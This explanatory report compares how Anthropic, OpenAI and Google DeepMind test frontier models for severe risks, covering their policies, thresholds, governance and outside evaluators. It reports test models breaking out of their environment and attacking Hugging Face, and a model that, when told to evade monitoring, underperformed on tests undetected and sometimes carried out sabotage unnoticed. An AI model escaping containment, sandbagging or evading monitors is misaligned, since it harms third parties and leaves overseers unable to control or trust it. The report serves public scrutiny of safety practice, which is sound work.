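# Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, OpenAI's Preparedness Team and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Work Compared

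## The three teams and who decides on their findings

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop the AI models Claude, GPT and Gemini, respectively. All three test their own models for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems, or automating AI research. Each has given at least part of this work to a specialist group: the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, the Preparedness team at OpenAI and the Frontier Safety Team at Google DeepMind. Each has also published a safety policy that sets rules on severe AI risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dates from September 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework from December 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) from May 2024.

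The three groups do rather different jobs, though they look like counterparts from the outside. None of the three policies gives the testers the final decision on a model.

### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, regardless of what it would do in normal use. Companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, so a test of the public version might measure the refusals and miss the ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers therefore use a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its highest settings and with the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get it to do. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since people may later find better ways to draw abilities out of the same model.

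Many of these tests try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) describes small experiments in which employees and outside participants worked through a written scenario about acquiring a bioweapon and planning its use. Some had a then-recent Claude model, and others had only the internet. Claude seemed to give some uplift, but even the best plan made with it contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. The models in that study are long out of date, but its design is still the plainest illustration of uplift.

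Uplift is a matter of degree, so a safety policy sets a capability threshold, which describes a level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. One of OpenAI's biology thresholds, for example, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, which means help well beyond what the person could have had from the tools of 2021. Experiments alone can't settle whether "some uplift" is "meaningful", so someone has to decide. In March 2025 Anthropic concluded that its models at the time fell short of its thresholds but were getting closer. It weighed the experiments against the opinions of biodefense experts, some of whom saw improvement in the model's knowledge of weaponization while others stressed the critical failures in its plans.

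A company has an interest in how its own models score, but there are good reasons for it to test them. It has the model before anyone else does and can remove the refusals. Safeguards also take months to build, so the company needs to learn of a dangerous ability well before launch. Anthropic has given a commercial reason too, writing that the work helps it move "faster, not slower" when test plans and thresholds are ready in advance. None of these reasons justifies letting the company judge the results alone, so it matters where the testers sit in the organization and who can overrule them.

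### Anthropic's Frontier Red Team

Red teaming is the security practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team grew out of work the company described in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), which applied the practice to AI abilities that bear on national security. In a later statement, *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, Anthropic wrote that a former UK government official on its technical staff, whom it did not name, was leading this work and launching a new research team for it. By the end of 2025, Logan Graham headed the team, and he gave that title on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* for a hearing on 17 December.

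Robert Heaton (2025), a member of the team, described it in *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* as a technical research group inside both the policy and research organizations. In March 2026 Anthropic moved the team into the new Anthropic Institute, led by Jack Clark, a co-founder who became Head of Public Benefit. The Institute also took in a team that studies how people use AI and another that tracks AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Its purpose is to tell the world what Anthropic learns as it builds its most advanced systems. Public Policy, which handles the company's positions on matters such as export controls, is a separate organization under Sarah Heck.

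The team's outward-facing position in the company suits its stated mission. Anthropic describes the Frontier Red Team's aim as "producing evidence of emerging risks and prototyping defenses against them", and says the evidence is meant for decision-makers in national security, policy and industry. The team interprets this mission broadly, as shown by its blog, which is addressed to policymakers, civil society and other AI researchers. In one project, Claude managed a small shop in the company's office for about a month. In another, staff tried to get a robot dog to perform complex tasks, to see how much Claude helped them. More recent work has included using Claude to prove security properties of over 100 open-source software libraries. Some of this work is directly useful to defenders, but little of it looks like a test against an RSP threshold.

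In early 2025 the Frontier Red Team evidently also ran some of the tests on which the RSP relies. Heaton was recruiting engineers to build and run evaluations for the policy, and a month later Anthropic credited the team's work with preparing the company for its thresholds. It is unclear whether the team has kept this role since moving to the Institute. Anthropic did not mention RSP testing when it announced the Institute, and it does not say on the team's current page that the team does this testing. The dangerous-capability results in Anthropic's system cards, the documents a company publishes with its models to describe its tests and safeguards, may therefore come from another group.

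### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI tied its team to a policy from the start. On 26 October 2023, for an AI safety summit in Britain, OpenAI described a Preparedness Framework it was developing. The first version, published on 18 December, established a dedicated Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee to review the team's findings.

The leadership of OpenAI's Preparedness Team has been unsettled. OpenAI moved its first head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024 without a public announcement, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, while Tejal Patwardhan managed daily operations. Candela stepped down in the spring of 2025 and became, in his words, "an intern" on a team that works on healthcare applications. A spokesperson then told Obsolete that OpenAI had gathered its safety governance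 under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and had already spread preparedness work over several teams.

About nine months after Candela's exit, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) described the job as leading the technical strategy and execution of the Preparedness Framework. CIOL's *OpenAI seeks Head of Preparedness as AI risks move center stage* reported pay of up to $555,000 plus equity and said the job was in Safety Systems, the group that oversees testing before public release. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026.

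About five months after he took the post, OpenAI changed the structure above him by merging its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who became VP of Research and Safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, pointed out that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research lead.

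The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models under test had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the report, which The Next Web covered in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over biological risk and cyber risk separately. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain, now described as head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at that point.

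Both accounts describe separate leads for separate subjects, but they disagree on whether that arrangement still counts as a team. The arrangement was not entirely new, given what the spokesperson had told Obsolete sixteen months before. It matters more whether anyone still has the job of looking across all the subjects. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, still listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. By August, Scandinaro had moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. In its reply, OpenAI named no successor but did name Jain, whose job is much broader than preparedness.

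One good reason to have a central team is that dangers in different subjects can combine, and separate specialists could each miss the combination. In the Preparedness Framework's example, a model that is good at hacking and can also work for long periods without direction might get around the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI uses to track every other risk. A central team also gives regulators, reporters and staff someone to question afterwards. The Next Web objected that under the new arrangement, people inside the teams that ship the product make the judgment, and OpenAI had not said who most of them were.

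There is also a reasonable case for spreading the work across the technical teams. A central risk office's warnings can be filed and ignored, because the people who write the assessments don't work on the models. Leads inside the technical teams can do the analysis alongside the engineering. The Next Web, which also made this argument, noted that many security organizations have reorganized this way and regarded it as an improvement.

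Only one case so far helps show which side is right. In early August, after the reported break-up, OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, because of its hacking ability. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, the company placed a model at Critical, the higher of its two thresholds, for the first time. The new structure did not prevent OpenAI from reaching and announcing an unwelcome finding, which should reassure critics somewhat. But when The Next Web wrote, OpenAI had not said who made the August decision. The finding also came weeks after a public embarrassment, when legislators were already writing letters, so it is weak evidence of how the structure will perform under less pressure. It is also possible to overstate the importance of organizational structure. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), David Robinson,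 who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Team

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Team began by coordinating the company-wide work that produced the first Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), according to *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). Its remit was to advance the science of assessing severe risks and to refine the framework as that science improved.

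Google DeepMind wanted warning before a model reached a Critical Capability Level, the FSF's term for a severe-risk threshold. A pass-or-fail test doesn't provide that warning, because every version of a model can fail a task until one succeeds. The team therefore studied ways to estimate how close a model is to succeeding at a task it fails, and asked expert forecasters to predict future abilities. It also built evaluations, with an emphasis on language models that act autonomously, and tried them on the company's best models at the time.

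Dragan and colleagues did not name the team's head or give its size. They said the company would periodically test new models, but did not assign this testing to the Frontier Safety Team. Their account dates from May 2024, and Google DeepMind has revised the framework several times since, most recently in April 2026. The account is still a good source on the team's original purpose, but a poor guide to who leads the team or reviews its work today.

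### Who decides

What happens to a team's results after a test is a better basis for comparing the three teams than headcount or output. The Frontier Red Team's page lists 38 posts, but many cover matters that don't affect any release. OpenAI has published its preparedness results mainly in system cards, under the company's name. The Frontier Safety Team's early work went into a framework and a research paper. A testing group's size and reputation also don't determine whether its findings can stop a launch.

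OpenAI follows the second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. Before deployment, every model the framework covers goes through automated tests with warning levels that staff set in advance. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group may conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or attacks by expert testers. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also judges whether the planned safeguards are sufficient. It then makes a recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. For models on the European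 market, the directors of OpenAI Ireland also have an oversight role.

The Safety Advisory Group has only an advisory role. Leadership appoints its chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and may decide without the group's participation. OpenAI wrote into the framework that the group has no power to "filibuster". The group is therefore only as independent as the chief executive allows. The board is formally a stronger check, but it has to choose to intervene. Employees provide a smaller check, since they may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. All of this may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

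Anthropic's RSP assigns the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for ensuring that the company carries out the policy. Google DeepMind's FSF assigns it to an "appropriate governance function", a term that does not specify a body or officer.

If a model from Anthropic or OpenAI later causes serious harm, an outsider can at least tell which office accepted the risk, whereas Google DeepMind's FSF does not make that clear. The decision is not independent at either Anthropic or OpenAI, however, because the chief executive, who is also responsible for revenue and release dates, makes or shares it, and a tester who disagrees cannot veto it.

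## What the companies' policies promise and what their reports show

Whoever makes the final decision on a model must apply limits the company set in advance, and the three companies' limits are quite different. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the fourth amendment since the company rewrote the policy in February. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025.

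| | Anthropic: RSP 3.4 | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind: FSF 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| Thresholds | Two for weapons, one for misalignment, one for automated research | High and Critical in each domain | One Critical Capability Level (CCL) for each kind of misuse and two for AI research; lower Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for weapons and misalignment |
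| What crossing one triggers | The company's own planned safeguards; stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A review of the remaining risk before release, with a written safety case at a CCL; a recommended level of security |
| Purely internal use | Covered for misalignment and automated research | Covered, most strictly at Critical | "High-risk" internal uses covered for AI research and misalignment; for misuse, only security of the model |
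| Publication | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models | Test results and reasoning with major releases | No fixed duty; an "aim to share" some findings with governments |

### Where the thresholds lie

Anthropic has two weapons thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the experts, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

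A model reaches Google's CCL for weapons if its help to "low to medium resourced actors" adds expected harm "at severe scale". Google doesn't say how many deaths or how much damage would count as severe, so two assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a Gemini model had reached the CCL.

The automated-research threshold in the RSP is more exact. It concerns AI that could replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. For now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research itself. It will treat the threshold as met in either of two cases:

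- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- It observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at double the normal rate, and automation plausibly explains much of the doubling.

Anthropic measures the doubling against both the rate of progress it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In the policy's example, computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years produce an 81-fold gain, so progress has doubled when that gain takes only one year. Doubling researchers' productivity is different and probably easier. Readers had pointed out that version 3.0 could mean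 either, and Anthropic (2026) clarified this in version 3.1.

The word "expects" lets Anthropic's threshold apply before any doubling shows up in the data. Google's nearest equivalent applies once a model "has been used" to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up substantially from historical rates, though Google gives no figure for "substantially". Its higher CCL requires a model that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires either a superhuman research agent or a pace, sustained for several months, at which a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A tripling of the pace would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall short of the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's.

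All of these definitions require someone to work out what caused a speed-up, which is hard when a company is also hiring staff and buying chips. Anthropic reported a similar difficulty in February 2026. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold in the policy it had at the time, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and needed more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

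### The missing cyber threshold

The RSP has no threshold for hacking, even though the Frontier Red Team publishes more on that subject than on any other. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have one. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal. Google's cyber CCL again uses the phrase "severe scale", here for the added harm from high-impact attacks.

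The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that every member company's framework identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. However, version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework sets no threshold for them.

There may be a principled reason for the gap. Anthropic reserves the RSP for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and most cyberattacks fall well short of that. Anthropic may still discuss hacking in its Risk Reports, which must cover the threats that have thresholds but can also cover others. But without a threshold for hacking, Anthropic can't be found in breach of one. If it thinks hacking could never do enough damage to qualify, it would help to say so and explain why.

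### What a crossing commits the company to

Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On novel weapons, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong case that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal their models. This would probably require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organization. Anthropic's own, more modest plan is to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting them.

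Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops, the least careful ones set the pace. The argument is serious, but it also changes what the thresholds are for, and critics say the change weakens the commitment to pause. In the RSP, Anthropic describes what it believes would make a dangerous model safe, and says it "cannot commit" to doing all of it alone.

Google's policy lets it consider whether other companies already offer similar abilities with weaker safeguards when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Google may also accept a lower level of security than it recommends if that matches what others apply to comparable models. Anthropic can use the same kind of reasoning, but its policy adds a step that Google's lacks. If the reasoning plays a major role in a decision to proceed while industry-wide risk is high, Anthropic must set out the comparison in its Risk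 Report, which the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then approve.

The policies also differ on models that are not released externally. If OpenAI finds a model Critical in cybersecurity, it must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model. Under the FSF, a Google model with the same hacking ability would need protection against theft, but safeguards against misuse would become mandatory only at external release, because Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. Google has a separate TCL for models that are good enough at stealth, and at understanding their own situation, to undermine human control. Reaching that level, unlike hacking ability alone, would bring high-risk internal uses under review.

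### What each company publishes

Anthropic's main publications on severe risk are system cards, Risk Reports and the Frontier Red Team's research posts. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule rather than with each new model. They must cover every publicly deployed model, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. Each report must describe the tests, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why Anthropic believes the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has analyzed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

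Anthropic may redact a Risk Report for legal reasons or to protect privacy, public safety, or its intellectual property. Intellectual property could cover a great deal. But Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists, try to justify it briefly, and give the full text to at least 200 employees. In some cases, outside reviewers also see a nearly complete version.

No such rules apply to the Frontier Red Team's posts. In July 2025, for example, Anthropic and the firm Pattern Labs described how Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 performed on hacking exercises, from isolated puzzles to simulated networks. They reported that Opus 4 did much better than earlier models but still had important limitations. Such posts can be more informative than a system card, but the team can choose what to write about and when to publish.

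OpenAI publishes system cards too, and in 2026 it added announcements about thresholds. The Preparedness Framework ties disclosure to major releases. OpenAI went further in August, when it warned about a model it had not yet released in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Google DeepMind publishes model cards and separate reports on its FSF assessments, although the FSF doesn't require it to publish either. The policy's disclosure clause applies only if a model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". In that case, Google says only that it aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities, where this would help safety. Google may also consider telling other outside organizations, but the clause doesn't mention informing the public.

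Google's practice is much better than this promise. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and covers all the FSF's risk domains, the safeguards against misuse and testing by independent outsiders. It also has a long assessment of the risk of losing control of the model, including a finding that AI had not significantly accelerated Google's AI research from end to end. But a company can abandon a voluntary practice more quietly than it can break a written rule, so Anthropic's duty to publish still has value even when Google's report is longer.

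### Three assessments of hacking ability

The Frontier Red Team published its post on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of whether an AI can find and exploit software flaws by itself. Because Mythos completed every task, CyBench can no longer measure how much better the next model is.

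The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used simulated company networks instead, and Mythos Preview succeeded on one. The Institute concluded that, once inside a network, the model could at least attack small and poorly defended company systems on its own. The simulation had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The Institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

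The RSP had no cyber threshold against which Anthropic could judge these results. Any limits it placed on Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability were therefore not required by such a threshold. An outsider can't use the policy to check whether those limits were sufficient or to predict how Anthropic will treat a stronger model.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that day that the company was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's assessment ended in the Critical finding of 1 September.

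OpenAI compared Astra throughout with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol while using far less text, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

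The expert-led work is the best evidence for the finding because it comes closest to the wording of the threshold, but it is also the hardest part for outsiders to check. In its announcement, OpenAI did not name the browser or the operating system, or say how often Astra failed. It had good reason to withhold technical details, and it was still reporting the two flaws from the benchmark to the software's maintainers, but a success rate would have revealed much less. The figures also describe Astra with the special access that OpenAI gives to approved defenders, so they overstate what an ordinary user can get from it.

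The finding contributed to a delay in OpenAI's model training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI paused its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It also began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, and said its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Part of the delay was a response to the attack on Hugging Face by other OpenAI models.

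OpenAI released Astra on 3 September after judging its safeguards sufficient. When tested with requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. Because Astra doesn't refuse every such request, OpenAI also relies on automated filters and monitoring. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, disclosed a weakness in the monitoring. When testers told Astra to evade it, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this result, but it makes the company's confidence in the safeguards harder to share.

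For the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google staff studied several major cyberattacks, worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step and asked how far AI might reduce it. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a related test with eight challenges covering four skills, including gathering information about a target and avoiding detection. Analyzing the attacker's costs connects a test score to real-world harm, but the result depends heavily on the cost estimates.

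Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL, to warn that a later model may reach it. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company documents. Google's report on the later Gemini 4 Argon assesses it against the same CCL and adds outside testing and separate checks on the cyber safeguards.

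The release of Argon shows that the threshold itself may have little effect on how Google releases a model. Google gave Argon to vetted cyber defenders without the usual guardrails at the start of October, as Kovacs reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026), and released it generally on 13 October. Google repeated the pattern with its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Constantin described the defenders' early access in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (2026) on 29 October, and Kavukcuoglu announced the general release in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026) on 10 November. Defenders got about two weeks' head start with each model, which no threshold in the FSF required. The FSF lets Google give a model to a small number of trusted testers even before a full capability assessment, if its governance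 function accepts the risk.

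## What outside testers may see and what testing incidents revealed

Early access to a model, such as Google gave to cyber defenders, lets outsiders find out what the model can do, but they learn little about how the company trains it, uses it internally or monitors it. Until recently, most outside testing was limited to this kind of access. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent teams test early versions of its models. For GPT-5, these teams examined hacking, deception, the planning of laboratory work and the model's ability to work alone for long periods.

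Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models is not enough, because companies use models internally long before release and much of the danger depends on the companies' procedures and monitoring as well as on the model. Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, argued that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it wanted to do embedded evaluations itself, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were indeed still being tested.

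In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, but the two companies' arrangements have turned out quite different.

### METR at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, although it accepts free use of their models. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so it doesn't need fees from developers. But it still depends on their cooperation, which is a subtler conflict of interest.

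Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, using company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) noted that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but can't veto their reports. Anthropic's standard of independence is that its evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

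Anthropic works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, which get less access and narrower rights to publish. It was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

The RSP requires little of this, since it mandates outside review of a Risk Report only in some cases. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the August 2026 report but had not done so when Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discussed it. METR reviewed two sections anyway. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting more scrutiny than its policy required, but it could stop doing so.

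### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

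*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit assessor Transluce, gives the most detailed terms. The six-week project, starting in early December, will examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their unedited reasoning. It will also see selected tests and a large number of records from earlier training and evaluation. OpenAI pays for computing but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff.

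OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

Apart from the redactions, Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public will therefore learn nothing from this pilot about those models, which outsiders have the fewest other ways to examine. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

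Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. They will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and may explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on their work. But if an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

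In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they may ask to speak to people not on the list.

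Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the scheme did not meet chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. That seems right, and the best evidence is Transluce's description of its own terms. The scheme may still satisfy a weaker promise, made by signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

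### What Google DeepMind discloses

Google DeepMind discloses less about its outside testers than Anthropic or OpenAI. Its report on Gemini 4 Argon includes independent testing, but Google does not appear to have published terms like Transluce's or announced that outsiders are working inside the company.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the clearest account of what Google has allowed outside testers to see. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies approved what METR disclosed, but METR wrote that they had held back nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in the report.

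So Google has allowed deep access at least once, but there is no public record of it doing so regularly. METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and pre-release evaluations of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model, but its list of publications includes no separate review of a Google model or report. METR has also tested the internal monitoring of agents at Anthropic and OpenAI, and found new weaknesses at both.

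### Government testers

Governments can test for dangers that private assessors can't easily study. The clearest case is Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The agency tested Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge in a classified setting, because a tester has to know weapons secrets to recognize a dangerous answer. Anthropic and the agency later built a filter to detect worrying conversations about nuclear technology. The agency is well qualified to judge Claude's answers, but the public can't check its judgment because the tests are classified.

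The UK AI Security Institute has been more open, publishing its results on Claude Mythos Preview. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models before and after release. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The testing was a practical success, but it addressed a narrower question than whether OpenAI's overall account of risk is sound.

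By April 2026, the newsletter Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* was treating official testing as a problem in its own right. At the time, CAISI was reportedly about to get a new director, Chris Fall. Public and private testing also overlap, since METR works with the UK institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

### How METR checked Anthropic's research speed

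METR's study of research at Anthropic is the fullest example so far of an outsider checking a company's claim about a threshold. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic planned changes to the public version.

METR's new study ran from 12 August to 29 October, so it began before Anthropic announced employee-like access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) put the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees, examined internal figures on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, and read the private version of the August Risk Report. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

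In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about the choice of analysis method, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks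 than its rivals' are.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that, with only the public models, the faster progress could be explained by a single jump at Mythos. The results from unreleased models make a lasting change more likely. METR could not have published those results under the terms Transluce accepted at OpenAI.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) cautioned in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and that the gains may not carry over to messier work.

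Doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. In the RSP's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year. To fit two such years into one while computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years' worth. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a range of two to three for the required speed-up in algorithmic progress. She assumed that researchers' labor and computing power for experiments contribute equally to better algorithms, so that progress depends on the square root of each. Labor would then have to speed up by the square of that range, or roughly four to nine times. She raised her guess to about ten because new ideas get harder to find.

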